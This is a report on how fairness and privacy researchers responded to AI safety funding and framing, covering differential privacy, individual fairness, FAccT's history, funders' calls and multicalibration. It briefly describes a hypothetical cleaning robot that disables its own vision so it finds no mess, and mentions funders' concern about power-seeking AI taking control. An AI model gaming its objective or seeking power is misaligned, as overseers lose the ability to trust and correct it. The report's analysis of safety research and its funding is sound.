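# How fairness and privacy researchers have responded to AI safety funding and framing

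## What are fairness and privacy research, and what counts as AI safety?

Fairness researchers study how automated decisions treat people and groups differently, and how to measure and reduce that difference. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the output of a computation changes little when someone adds or removes one person's data. Both come from computer science and developed around systems already in use, such as credit scoring, targeted advertising, census tables and medical databases.

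AI safety has a separate history and two meanings. In the narrow sense, it is research to prevent misalignment, misuse and loss of control of highly capable AI, while the broad sense includes research to prevent any harm from AI. Alignment, a related term, means making an AI system pursue what its users or designers intend. Funders have invited, and sometimes required, fairness and privacy groups to describe their work as AI safety or alignment. The groups have responded differently, partly because they disagree about what these terms cover.

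### Differential privacy

People in a dataset can still be identified after their names are removed. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, gives two well-known examples. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that ZIP code, birth date and sex together singled out 87.1% of respondents to the 1990 US census. Other researchers matched anonymized Netflix viewing histories to public profiles on a film website. Published totals can also reveal private information. If a hospital publishes the number of its patients with a disease, and then the same number leaving out one named man, subtracting one from the other reveals whether he has it.

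Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. Cummings and Sarathy (2024), in *Centering Policy and Practice*, give the standard definition. Take a randomised algorithm M and two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

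In words, one person's record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The factor is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.72 at ε = 1. Suppose a published health statistic has a 10% chance of leading a woman's insurer to raise her premium if she stays out of the study. With δ at zero, taking part can raise that chance to about 11% at ε = 0.1 and about 27% at ε = 1. The δ term allows for rare failures. It has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the dataset, because otherwise an algorithm that published one randomly chosen person's full record would meet the definition.

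Algorithms usually meet the definition by adding noise. The simplest example is a survey method from 1965, which predates the definition. A respondent who is asked an embarrassing yes-or-no question flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, the respondent tells the truth. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone with the trait then says "yes" three times in four, and someone without it one time in four. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. A single "yes" doesn't prove that the respondent has the trait, but the survey can still estimate how common the trait is. If 35% of the answers are "yes", the true share is about 20%.

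Two further properties explain much of the definition's appeal to theorists. Later processing of a private output can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. And when analysts run several private computations on the same data, they can calculate the total privacy loss. Older anonymisation methods can fail when the same data is released repeatedly, sometimes after only two releases.

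Privacy protection reduces accuracy. Cyffers reports that the best models without it score around 90% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, while a fully private one with ε = 8 scores 39.2%. Although ε = 8 literally permits a factor of nearly 3,000, Cyffers argues that intuition drawn from small cases tends to overstate the risk. In the coin-flip survey, a person's true answer comes out 75% of the time. If respondents were picking one emoji out of 3,790, the same 75% would correspond to an ε of about 9.3.

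Even with a low ε, differential privacy does not protect everything that people call privacy. Its guarantee compares what an attacker learns with what the attacker would have learned had the person stayed out of the data. Cummings and Sarathy give the example of using aggregate census figures to infer someone's race from a surname. Some people would call this a privacy violation, but advocates of differential privacy would not, because the link between surnames and race exists whether or not that person answered the census. The guarantee also concerns individuals and small groups, so it does little for a community that objects to what a dataset reveals about all of its members together. Apple, Google and the US Census Bureau have nonetheless adopted differential privacy.

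### Group fairness and individual fairness

Suppose a bank approves 60% of loan applicants from group A and 40% from group B. Group fairness, the most common kind of fairness measure, compares such rates. One version, statistical parity, requires the rates to be equal, but the bank's differ by 20 percentage points.

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) argued that parity between groups is not enough, since a decision-maker can satisfy it and still treat individuals badly. An employer could interview equal shares of each group but choose the weakest candidates from the minority, whose poor results would then seem to justify later discrimination. An employer could also do similar damage through ignorance. If one group steers its most talented students towards engineering and another towards finance, a recruiter who looks only for economists will miss the most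 talented members of the first group, even when selecting from both groups at equal rates.

Their alternative starts from the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. It needs a number d(x, y) for how different two people x and y are with respect to the task at hand, and a classifier M that assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes. Individual fairness is then the condition that, for every pair of people,

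D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures the gap between two distributions. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. If two loan applicants are at distance 0.05 and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must lie between 65% and 75%. This is why the classifier has to be random: a fixed cut-off would give two nearly identical people on either side of it opposite answers with certainty. A bank could satisfy the condition trivially by giving everyone the same odds. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the bank state what its errors cost, and they showed that a linear program, a standard and efficient kind of optimisation, finds the cheapest rule that is still fair.

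The same formula gives differential privacy when it is applied to databases instead of people. Let the distance between two databases be ε times the number of records in which they differ, and let D be the logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two give to any output. For two databases one record apart, the Lipschitz condition then limits that ratio to e^ε, which is differential privacy with δ equal to zero. Dwork and colleagues therefore described their notion of fairness as a generalisation of differential privacy. They also used the exponential mechanism, a tool from the privacy literature, to build fair classifiers with less computation than the linear program needs. They proved that it works well when the space of individuals has a fairly simple geometry. They noted that many spaces in machine learning have such a geometry, though the space of databases does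 not.

The analogy is weakest in how the two fields measure distance. In privacy this means counting records, but in fairness somebody has to decide which borrowers resemble each other, which is close to the whole moral question. Dwork and colleagues called access to such a metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and suggested that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organisation propose one. Nine years later *More Than Privacy* (2020), a survey of differential privacy in AI, still listed measuring similarity as an open problem.

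The two kinds of fairness can also conflict. Dwork and colleagues proved that individual fairness guarantees parity between two groups only when the groups are close together under the metric. If group B's applicants have much lower credit scores on average, and the metric follows credit scores, then approving 60% of group A and 40% of group B may be fair to individuals. The paper offers a procedure for such cases, called "fair affirmative action", which enforces parity and relaxes the similarity condition between members of different groups. Whether to use this procedure is a political choice that the mathematics does not settle.

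Dwork co-wrote both definitions, which also share mathematics. This report therefore treats fairness and privacy researchers together. The overlap also helps explain why theorists could carry methods from one subject to another with so little change.

### How fairness research broadened

Moritz Hardt, who also co-wrote the individual fairness paper, helped to create a venue for the subject. In *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, he and Barocas announced a workshop for December 2014 at a leading machine learning conference. They started from a White House report on big data, which had warned of discriminatory effects even where nobody intended them. Most of their questions were technical, such as which formal fairness properties are meaningful and how to test whether an existing classifier complies with a policy.

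The workshop series, known as FAT/ML, led to a full conference in New York in February 2018, which has been called FAccT since 2020. The first conference had 17 peer-reviewed papers and more than 450 attendees, and its organisers aimed to bring technical researchers together with lawyers and social scientists. Technical work dominated at first. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, classified the 224 papers from the first four years and found that 69% dealt with fairness, usually as differences in outcomes between groups. They labelled 61.3% as science and engineering, 29.7% as humanities, social science or arts, and 9.9% as law, with some papers under more than one heading. They also cited complaints from within the community that mathematical definitions of fairness were crowding out pressing matters such as AI governance. By 2021, however, the share of legal, ethical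 and social-science work was rising.

The 2026 programme is quite different. FAccT (2026) received 985 submissions and accepted 325. By main area, 115 of these were on evaluation (which includes audits of working systems), 78 on people's experiences of and interactions with computer systems, 40 on power and practice, 30 on law and policy, and 30 on normative questions. Only 32 were on system development and deployment, the area closest to the mathematics of fair classifiers.

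The term "fairness researcher" can therefore cover both a theorist who proves bounds for a classifier and a lawyer who studies discrimination claims, and there is no particular reason to expect them to take the same view of AI safety. Many fairness researchers would place themselves in AI ethics, the wider field that contains fairness, accountability and much privacy research and that centres on harms to people and groups. When Laufer and colleagues asked members of this community which values the conference should address beyond those in its name, the replies included both privacy and safety. Only 60 of the 918 people they emailed responded, so the survey shows that some members were interested in safety but gives little evidence of how common that interest was.

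### The narrow and broad senses of AI safety

Much of the later argument goes back to how researchers first defined safety as a technical subject. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design of an AI system. They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going around it, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess. It might also need more human feedback than anyone has time to give, try a wet mop on an electrical outlet, or do damage in an office by following habits learned on a factory floor.

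"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats fairness and privacy as separate from accidents, its main subject, without quite excluding them from safety. In the introduction, Amodei and colleagues wrote that they "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy", then turned to accidents as "another class of problem". They also noted that public discussion often uses "AI safety" to mean reducing accident risk, which could be taken to leave out fairness and privacy. Near the end of the paper, however, they listed both under "Related Problems in Safety", along with security, abuse, transparency and policy. They wrote that many of these topics overlap with accidents, that research on them was urgent, and that they expected fruitful contact between the two sets of problems.

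The boundary it draws also looks odd by present standards. It lists deliberate misuse, under "abuse", alongside fairness and privacy, although misuse now belongs to the narrow sense of AI safety. The same part of the paper describes research on superintelligence as a neighbouring effort. Amodei and colleagues thought that a productive discussion of accidents did not need extreme scenarios, which could make it needlessly speculative. The 2016 paper is therefore poor evidence that technical safety research was chiefly about existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) from the outset.

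More fundamentally, accidents and unfairness could not be cleanly separated because accidents are defined by their cause, a system doing something its designer didn't want, while unfairness is defined by who bears the harm. If a bank wants to predict repayment and its model turns away reliable borrowers from one group, the bank has had an accident and has also discriminated. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) examines related cases. It matches three of the five problems with real deployments and looks for aspects of what went wrong that the original framework leaves out.

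Governments have tended to use "AI safety" in the broad sense. In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) to fulfil an assignment from the 2023 Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence. The guidelines are about software that protects personal data and do not address loss of control over AI.

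Researchers often use the narrow sense, particularly when contrasting safety with ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe safety as a tradition concerned with very capable systems, deception and existential risk, and ethics as one concerned with harms that deployed AI systems already cause. They sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by keyword. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Individual researchers were less divided than that figure suggests, since 51% of authors with at least two papers in the set had mixed the two vocabularies in their work. Keywords are also a rough measure, because they depend on how authors choose to label their work, and those labels are in dispute.

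### Adopting, refusing and contesting the safety frame

Calling research AI safety or alignment puts it in a safety frame, whatever field it came from. Some fairness and privacy researchers have adopted this frame, bringing methods such as multicalibration and machine unlearning. Multicalibration requires predicted probabilities to be accurate within many overlapping groups as well as on average. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data or learned certain knowledge. Other researchers have refused the frame and still describe their work as fairness, accountability or privacy, sometimes while studying the same systems as safety researchers.

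A third response, already heard in the summer of 2016, is to contest the framing itself. In *Transcript*, a podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with long-term risks from AI, Conn (2016) recalled watching four White House symposia at which researchers repeatedly insisted on discussing only short-term issues. This objection later developed into the displacement charge, the claim that attention, money or talent given to future AI risks is taken from work on present harms. Other critics accept the word "safety" but dispute its narrow meaning.

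In its 2027 call for papers, FAccT invites "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety", which study a system together with the people and organisations around it, and lists value alignment among its topics. But it rules out work on "purely hypothetical concerns".

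## Who paid for this research, and what did safety funders ask for?

Researchers usually need money long before they have a paper to submit to a conference such as FAccT, and funders set their own conditions. In the early programmes for fairness researchers, funders asked for work on fairness. From 2021, funders in several large calls asked for work on safety or alignment instead.

### Who funded fairness research

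In 2019 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds academic research, opened a programme on fairness in AI with Amazon. Each partner committed up to $10 million over three years, according to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. In the first call for proposals, NSF (2019) promised that Amazon would play no part in choosing the winners, but Amazon did help fund them. For example, NYU's project *End-to-End Fairness for Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making in the Public Sector* had a budget of $1 million, of which $375,000 came from Amazon as unrestricted gifts.

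NSF required projects to "clearly be driven by fairness considerations and show computational innovation". Titles had to begin with "FAI:", and NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked three labelled sections. It expected the lead researcher to have expertise in computer science, so lawyers and social scientists would normally have joined as partners. It suggested that proposals centred on differential privacy go to a separate cybersecurity programme. NSF hoped the projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems" and help the United States profit from the technology. This aim was a better fit for researchers who wanted to repair biased systems than for those who wanted some systems withdrawn.

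The programme ran for three rounds. In the last round, in 2022, NSF announced up to $9.5 million for 13 projects, on subjects including speech recognition that works for more kinds of speakers, graduate admissions, and the risk scores that juvenile courts use. One award went to the University of Pennsylvania, where some fairness theorists later began working on alignment.

The Simons Foundation, a private funder, paid for mathematical research on fairness. Its *New Simons Collaboration Aims to Provide a Mathematical Language for Fairness* (2021) describes a grant of $2 million a year, shared by 13 theoretical computer scientists. The grant began in January 2021 and was to last four years, with a possible extension to seven. Interest in the mathematics of fairness had grown quickly after 2016, when the news site ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that some US courts used to predict whether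 a defendant would be arrested again. ProPublica reported that COMPAS overestimated the risk for Black Americans and underestimated it for white Americans. Theorists soon proved that, in most circumstances, no such score can satisfy two common definitions of fairness at once.

The Simons Foundation set looser terms than NSF. The researchers worked on their own projects, met regularly and sent status reports. The foundation planned to judge the collaboration by its papers and by whether it brought more students and postdocs into the subject. Omer Reingold, the Stanford computer scientist who directs the collaboration, compared fairness to cryptography in the 1980s, when many of the basic definitions were still missing.

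### Early worries about company money

Companies also funded fairness researchers directly, and some academics worried about this before most of the large safety funding calls existed. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compared technology companies' spending on universities with the tobacco industry's. Tobacco companies had paid for research partly to look responsible and to steer scientists away from studying the dangers of smoking.

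To find out how common company money was, they listed the 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and checked published CVs and websites for support from any of 14 companies, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. They could determine the direct funding of 149 professors, and 77 of these (52%) had received a grant or award from one of the companies. Under their widest criteria, which also counted company-funded graduate study and any past job, consultancy or internship with the companies, the figure was 125 out of 148 (84%).

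People often remember the 84% figure, but it excludes 119 professors whom Abdalla and Abdalla could not classify because they had published too little about themselves. The true share would be 47% if none of them had ties to the companies and 91% if all of them did. The wide measure also gives one student internship the same weight as a large current grant.

Among professors with at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness since 2015, 19 of the 33 with known funding (58%) had received company grants or awards, and 32 (97%) had some financial tie. Among AI professors with known funding, the rates were 58% (48 of 83) and 88%. Abdalla and Abdalla included this comparison because they suspected that companies' general interest in AI might explain much of the high rates among ethics researchers, and for grants and awards it seems to. The gap in financial ties amounts to about three people in a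 group of 33, and the AI group's counts for individual universities don't add up to the printed total.

Abdalla and Abdalla argued that researchers who need money will adjust their questions to suit potential funders, and that long contact with companies makes the companies' view of ethics seem natural. They thought this favoured work that treats fairness as a mathematical problem with a technical solution. They noted that Google had sponsored FAccT in each of its first three years, and found that between 2015 and 2019 only one ethics-related workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had no organiser with company ties. They did not question the integrity of individual academics or accuse the companies of deliberately corrupting research, which they said they could not prove.

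Some colleagues replied that peer review was protection enough. Abdalla and Abdalla answered that medicine and public health also had peer review, but had not relied on it to solve the problem of tobacco money. This is a good answer to the claim that influence is impossible. The study shows how widespread the ties were at four elite universities, but it doesn't establish that they influenced research, because it never compared what funded and unfunded professors wrote. Most later arguments about safety money also lack such a comparison.

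### What safety funders asked for

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was one of the largest of these funders. It works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It became interested in AI because it was concerned that very capable systems might acquire undesirable aims and take control from people, so it mostly used "safety" in the narrow sense.

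The *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, one of Open Philanthropy's earlier programmes, funded PhD students. It set aside about $1 million over five years for the 2021 class, which staff chose from 397 applicants. They looked for academic ability, careful reasoning and "interest in making the long-term, large-scale impacts of AI a ...". Once selected, fellows had a "broad mandate" to work out which research was most valuable. The class included Meena Jagadeesan, a Berkeley student whose advisers included Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the individual fairness paper. Her profile described work on the incentives that automated decisions create and on fairness in multi-stage systems, and did not mention misalignment or existential risk. At least in her case, a fairness researcher could win the fellowship and continue to describe her work as fairness.

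Open Philanthropy's 2021–22 call for projects on deep learning was much more specific. It offered up to $1 million over two years for work in one of four directions:

- measuring and forecasting risks from misaligned systems
- improving the human feedback that developers use to train models
- interpretability, which means working out how a network produces its answers
- making models truthful and honest

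Applicants had to explain what they would do, what they hoped to learn and how this would help. For the last part, Open Philanthropy wanted them to link their work to particular failures. One was inadequate feedback, where people can't judge a system's behaviour well enough to train it. Another was misgeneralisation, where a system behaves well in training but competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. Applicants could instead show another way their work would reduce the risk of power-seeking AI depriving humanity of its influence over the future. Open Philanthropy warned that the answers had to make sense and that it would "examine them critically".

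A fairness researcher with a method for finding groups on which a model fails might have written such an answer, since a model that works for one population but not another has generalised badly. But the proposal would have had to convince a reviewer that this was connected to loss of control. Open Philanthropy did not ask applicants to share its outlook. The two staff members who set out its background views wanted researchers to understand those views, but noted that they might not represent the whole organisation. They also advised applicants to spend most of the proposal on the plan and its expected results.

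Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* first listed a total of about $14.5 million in grants. By May 2025, Good Ventures' version of the same page listed $16.6 million. Nearly all of the 24 recipients named in the later version worked at universities, and they included professors at all four universities that Abdalla and Abdalla had studied.

The Future of Life Institute's fellowships, named after the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, cover an even narrower subject, "AI existential safety". The institute defines this as research into the most likely ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, or technical work that could help make that risk extremely low. It offers PhD students five years of tuition, a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada, and $10,000 for research costs. Unusually, postdoctoral fellows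 who join a leading AI company within two years of finishing must give half of their gross pay to charity. The companies named in the pledge are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Abdalla and Abdalla also had some concerns about researchers' later careers, but their remedy was to separate universities from company money.

NSF opened a safety programme in February 2023, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) required applicants to state in plain English what safety meant for their system, explain why it was critical, and show how they would test it. Each proposal needed a section headed "Safety Plan" and three other labelled sections, and NSF would not review a proposal that left any of them out. The programme excluded proposals that studied machine learning without also focusing on its safety, those that expected safety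 to improve merely because a system became more accurate, and those on securing systems against adversaries.

This is the clearest case of a funder requiring researchers to describe their work as safety. NSF had used a very similar format for fairness four years earlier, though, with compulsory sections and "FAI:" titles. NSF also defined safety fairly broadly. It included systems used in criminal justice and finance, and counted a model that reports unjustified confidence as unsafe. A researcher working on calibration could have met that definition without mentioning extinction. The ban on adversarial security was probably more awkward for privacy researchers, many of whom study what an attacker could extract from a model.

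The first awards, $10.9 million for 11 projects, went largely to robotics, self-driving vehicles, power grids and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. According to NSF's published summaries, only one project aimed to prevent bias and discrimination. It also aimed to align AI with human values, and it planned to check the output of systems that generate text and other sequences. Open Philanthropy's involvement did not make existential risk the programme's focus, and the programme funded little fairness research.

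Later in 2023, by contrast, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million for work on aligning systems more capable than people, on the premise that superintelligence could arrive within ten years. Academic labs, non-profits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. OpenAI required no previous work on alignment and was keen to fund researchers new to the subject, but the grants were only for alignment work. It listed weak-to-strong generalisation (whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model), interpretability and the use of AI to help people check AI, and was open to other directions.

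OpenAI ran these grants with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Abdalla and Abdalla had cited a report in *The Intercept* that Schmidt had received advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. OpenAI was also on their list of 14 companies. If company money can shape ethics research in the way they feared, there is no obvious reason why it couldn't shape safety research too.

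The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, philanthropies and companies, including Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. In the first half of 2026, the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute received more than 800 applications from researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

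The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* requires projects to aim either to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, or to design systems that never attempt them. The institute divides these aims into questions for particular disciplines and invites anyone who sees a connection with their own research to apply. Successful applicants include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, whose project is about how rules and information could shape an AI system's behaviour. Theorists from outside alignment could therefore take part using their existing methods, provided they applied them to misaligned AI.

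Canada used the word "safety" more loosely. In January 2025, Hemmadi reported in *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks* that CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, had C$27 million in federal money for a programme attached to the new Canadian AI Safety Institute. The programme's topics included identifying AI-generated content and protecting privacy in health care. One of its two directors was Nicolas Papernot, a University of Toronto professor who works on privacy in machine learning.

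CIFAR funded ten one-year projects that June, at C$100,000 each. They included a tool to detect foreign interference, safety systems for automated chemistry laboratories, and a way to stop image generators from memorising private data (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Others dealt with alignment through debate and with the risks of AI agents. In November 2025 CIFAR added "AI safety Networks" on fake evidence in court and on inequality between languages. The language network could also have fitted in a fairness programme. CIFAR also helps to fund the Alignment Project, so it pays for safety research in both senses of the term.

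| Programme | Opened | Money | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF and Amazon | 2019 | up to $20 million | fairness in AI |
| Simons Foundation | 2021 | $2 million a year | theory of fairness |
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | 2021 | $16.6 million | alignment of deep learning systems |
| NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | 2023 | $20 million | safety of systems that learn |
| OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | 2023 | $10 million | alignment of superhuman AI |
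| CIFAR | 2025 | C$27 million | safety in the broad sense |
| UK AI Security Institute and partners | 2025 | £27 million | alignment and control |

Open Philanthropy also opened a larger call in 2025, planning to spend about $40 million in five months on 21 areas of technical safety. One area was "robust unlearning", which has roots in privacy research. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest of only 300 words.

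The four American calls for safety research in this account total about $87 million, about three times the $28 million that NSF, Amazon and the Simons Foundation initially promised for fairness research. These totals cover only prominent programmes, so they don't show how much funding each field received overall. They leave out ordinary university budgets, general NSF grants and most company spending.

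### Rules, scores and anticipation

A funder can influence how researchers describe their work by refusing to consider some proposals, scoring others higher, or leading applicants to guess what it wants. The quality of the evidence varies greatly among these three.

Eligibility rules are the best documented, because funders publish them. Examples include NSF's compulsory "Safety Plan" and the Future of Life Institute's definition of existential safety. Someone who refused to write a safety plan could not get a Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grant. The rules provide much less evidence of how many fairness or privacy researchers wanted such a grant.

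Scoring leaves more to judgement. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* lists five criteria for the Alignment Project: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and the team and its resources. Under relevance, the research "must align with the objectives of the Alignment Project". The institute advises applicants who are unsure whether they qualify to apply anyway and let it decide. It hasn't explained why some 700 applications failed at the first stage, so we can't tell how often an unconvincing link to alignment was the reason. Open Philanthropy's promise to examine explanations of impact critically also left room for judgement.

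The Alignment Project also helped applicants revise their proposals. Each shortlisted team spent about four weeks working with a "Research Sponsor" from the programme, and the UK AI Security Institute reported that this helped teams "sharpen their theory of change", meaning their explanation of how the research would lead to the intended benefit. A panel independent of the sponsors then made the final assessment. The sponsors' advice is probably the most direct documented influence on wording in any of these programmes, though it came after applicants had already chosen to present their work as alignment. Many researchers would also welcome a month of expert advice.

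Anticipation is much harder to observe, because a proposal that nobody writes leaves no record. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about why so few studies in these fields involve human participants. They suggest that technical wording in funding calls has the effect of "discouraging human-centered proposals before they are written", and they name OpenAI's fast grants and the Alignment Project as examples.

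The argument is plausible, but they make it in their recommendations, and none of their interview evidence directly supports it. They quote nobody who changed or abandoned a proposal because of either call. The closest account comes from a student whose adviser cared only about better benchmark scores and general AI. The student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. This plan was a response to the adviser, and the student did not mention a safety funder.

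The survey also gives the argument little support. Bo and colleagues asked researchers to rate, from 0 to 4, how much various obstacles had hindered research with human participants. Lack of funding averaged 2.2 among sociotechnical researchers and 2.1 among technical researchers. Lack of time was a bigger problem overall. One interviewee who reviews grant applications had seen what the paper calls "promising movement" towards sociotechnical work in safety and ethics funding. The cost of the research may explain more than wording does. One interviewee needed about $300,000 for a study of how people work with AI and lost the grant, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000.

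Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from one conference on safe and ethical AI, so their sample would miss researchers who had given up on such venues. Their results therefore don't rule out widespread anticipation, but they also don't include the testimony from applicants needed to support that claim.

Money can also influence a field by bringing people together, without conditions on any particular proposal. In *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2023) examined how the AI safety community formed around ideas from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. They describe how the community's web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions reinforce one another. A newcomer can read about existential risk on a forum, get career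 advice there, and then work on problems that the same community has chosen and rewards. Bo and colleagues cite the work among criticisms that such ties made the field ideologically uniform and shut out outsiders.

Some of the grant programmes fit this description. Open Philanthropy posted its 2021–22 call on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, and planned to bring its PhD fellows together once or twice a year. It wanted a community with "a culture of trust, debate, excitement, and intellectual excellence". But building a community is a normal aim for a research funder. The Simons Foundation wanted more students in fairness theory, and NSF's fairness programme held two meetings a year for its grant holders. Ahmed and colleagues also explain how shared assumptions can spread with the money, a process that is harder to see in a list of eligibility rules.

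### Cuts in the United States and the position in late 2026

Federal funding for fairness research was already running out when the US government changed in January 2025. NSF and Amazon had held their last funding round three years earlier, and the NYU award ended that month. On 18 April 2025, NSF announced that it had terminated awards that did not match its priorities, including some on diversity, equity and inclusion and some on misinformation. NSF did not name fairness in AI, but a project that measures discrimination could easily seem to count as diversity, equity and inclusion work. A count of active fairness grants before and after that date would mix cancelled awards with awards that had expired.

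The US government also changed its vocabulary. In *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful Models*, Knight (2025) reported in *Wired* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had a new agreement for organisations working with its US AI Safety Institute. The agreement no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of these partners, and it asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". A fairness researcher who had adopted the word "safety" to please federal officials would have gained nothing from it under this agreement. In June 2025 the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

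Other funders have continued to support both fields. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million plan focused on AI's effects on democracy, education, work and other areas. This focus is closer to AI ethics than to safety in the narrow sense. The budget is far larger than that of any programme in the table, though probably only part of it will pay for academic research. The UK AI Security Institute planned a second round of the Alignment Project for summer 2026.

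The Simons collaboration is in its sixth year, beyond its original four. The original award allows it to run until the end of 2027, and the Simons Foundation's *The Theory of Algorithmic Fairness* lists its next annual meeting for February 2027. Two scheduled speakers have links to safety programmes. Shafi Goldwasser is one of the UK AI Security Institute's expert advisers on the Alignment Project, and Tatsunori Hashimoto received money from Open Philanthropy's 2021–22 call.

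Safety was already part of the collaboration's programme by then. At the Simons Foundation's *2026 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting*, Sarah Cen of Carnegie Mellon University spoke about "AI Safety and Accountability". Much of her talk was about audits and how a plaintiff with little access to a system could use the trade-off between its accuracy and its fairness as evidence. Another speaker, Natalie Collina, asked whether competition between AI providers could give a doctor the same results as a perfectly aligned system. The meeting was funded by a fairness grant whose stated goals were about the foundations of fairness, and no safety funding call required either speaker to mention safety or alignment.

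## How did fairness theory become alignment research?

Natalie Collina, who spoke about competing AI providers at the 2026 Simons meeting, works with a group of theorists at the University of Pennsylvania that includes Aaron Roth. Roth wrote a textbook on differential privacy with Cynthia Dwork in 2014 and co-wrote a paper on fairness to overlapping subgroups in 2018. Since 2024, Roth and colleagues have written several papers that they connect with alignment. Some of the mathematics in these papers comes from fairness research, so readers can trace fairly precisely what moved from one subject to the other.

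### Calibration and multicalibration

Suppose a bank's model gives each of 100 loan applicants a 0.7 chance of repaying, and 70 of them repay. The model is calibrated at this value because the share of applicants who repaid matches its prediction. Now suppose the applicants came from two groups of 50, and 45 people repaid in group A but only 25 in group B. The repayment rates were 0.9 for group A and 0.5 for group B, so the prediction was accurate overall but too low for group A and too high for group B. A bank that based its interest rates on this prediction would overcharge group A to cover the losses from group B.

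Multicalibration rules this out. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum introduced it in 2018, and *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes their idea as "a notion of multi-group fairness". Let f(x) be the predicted probability for person x, and let y be 1 if the person repays and 0 otherwise. The predictor f is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if, for every group g in the collection and every predicted value v,

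E[y | f(x) = v and x is in g] = v.

In words, among the members of any one group who receive a prediction of 0.7, 70% must repay. Working algorithms allow a small error.

The groups can overlap. A woman of 25 is in both the group of women and the group of people under 30, and the predictions have to be accurate for both. Most algorithms look for a group and a predicted value where the average outcome doesn't match the prediction, correct the prediction there, and search again. Correcting the predictions for women may make those for people under 30 less accurate, but the process still finishes because each correction lowers the squared error, the usual measure of how far predictions are from outcomes. In the bank's case, replacing 0.7 with 0.9 and 0.5 cuts the total squared error over the 100 applicants from 21 to 17. Squared error can't fall below zero, so if every correction lowers it by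 some minimum amount, the number of corrections is limited.

This also means the bank doesn't have to give up accuracy for this kind of fairness, whereas it usually would for differential privacy. But the fairness is limited, because multicalibration requires accuracy about each group rather than statistical parity. The corrected model gives group A much better odds than group B, so a bank that used it could approve the two groups at very different rates.

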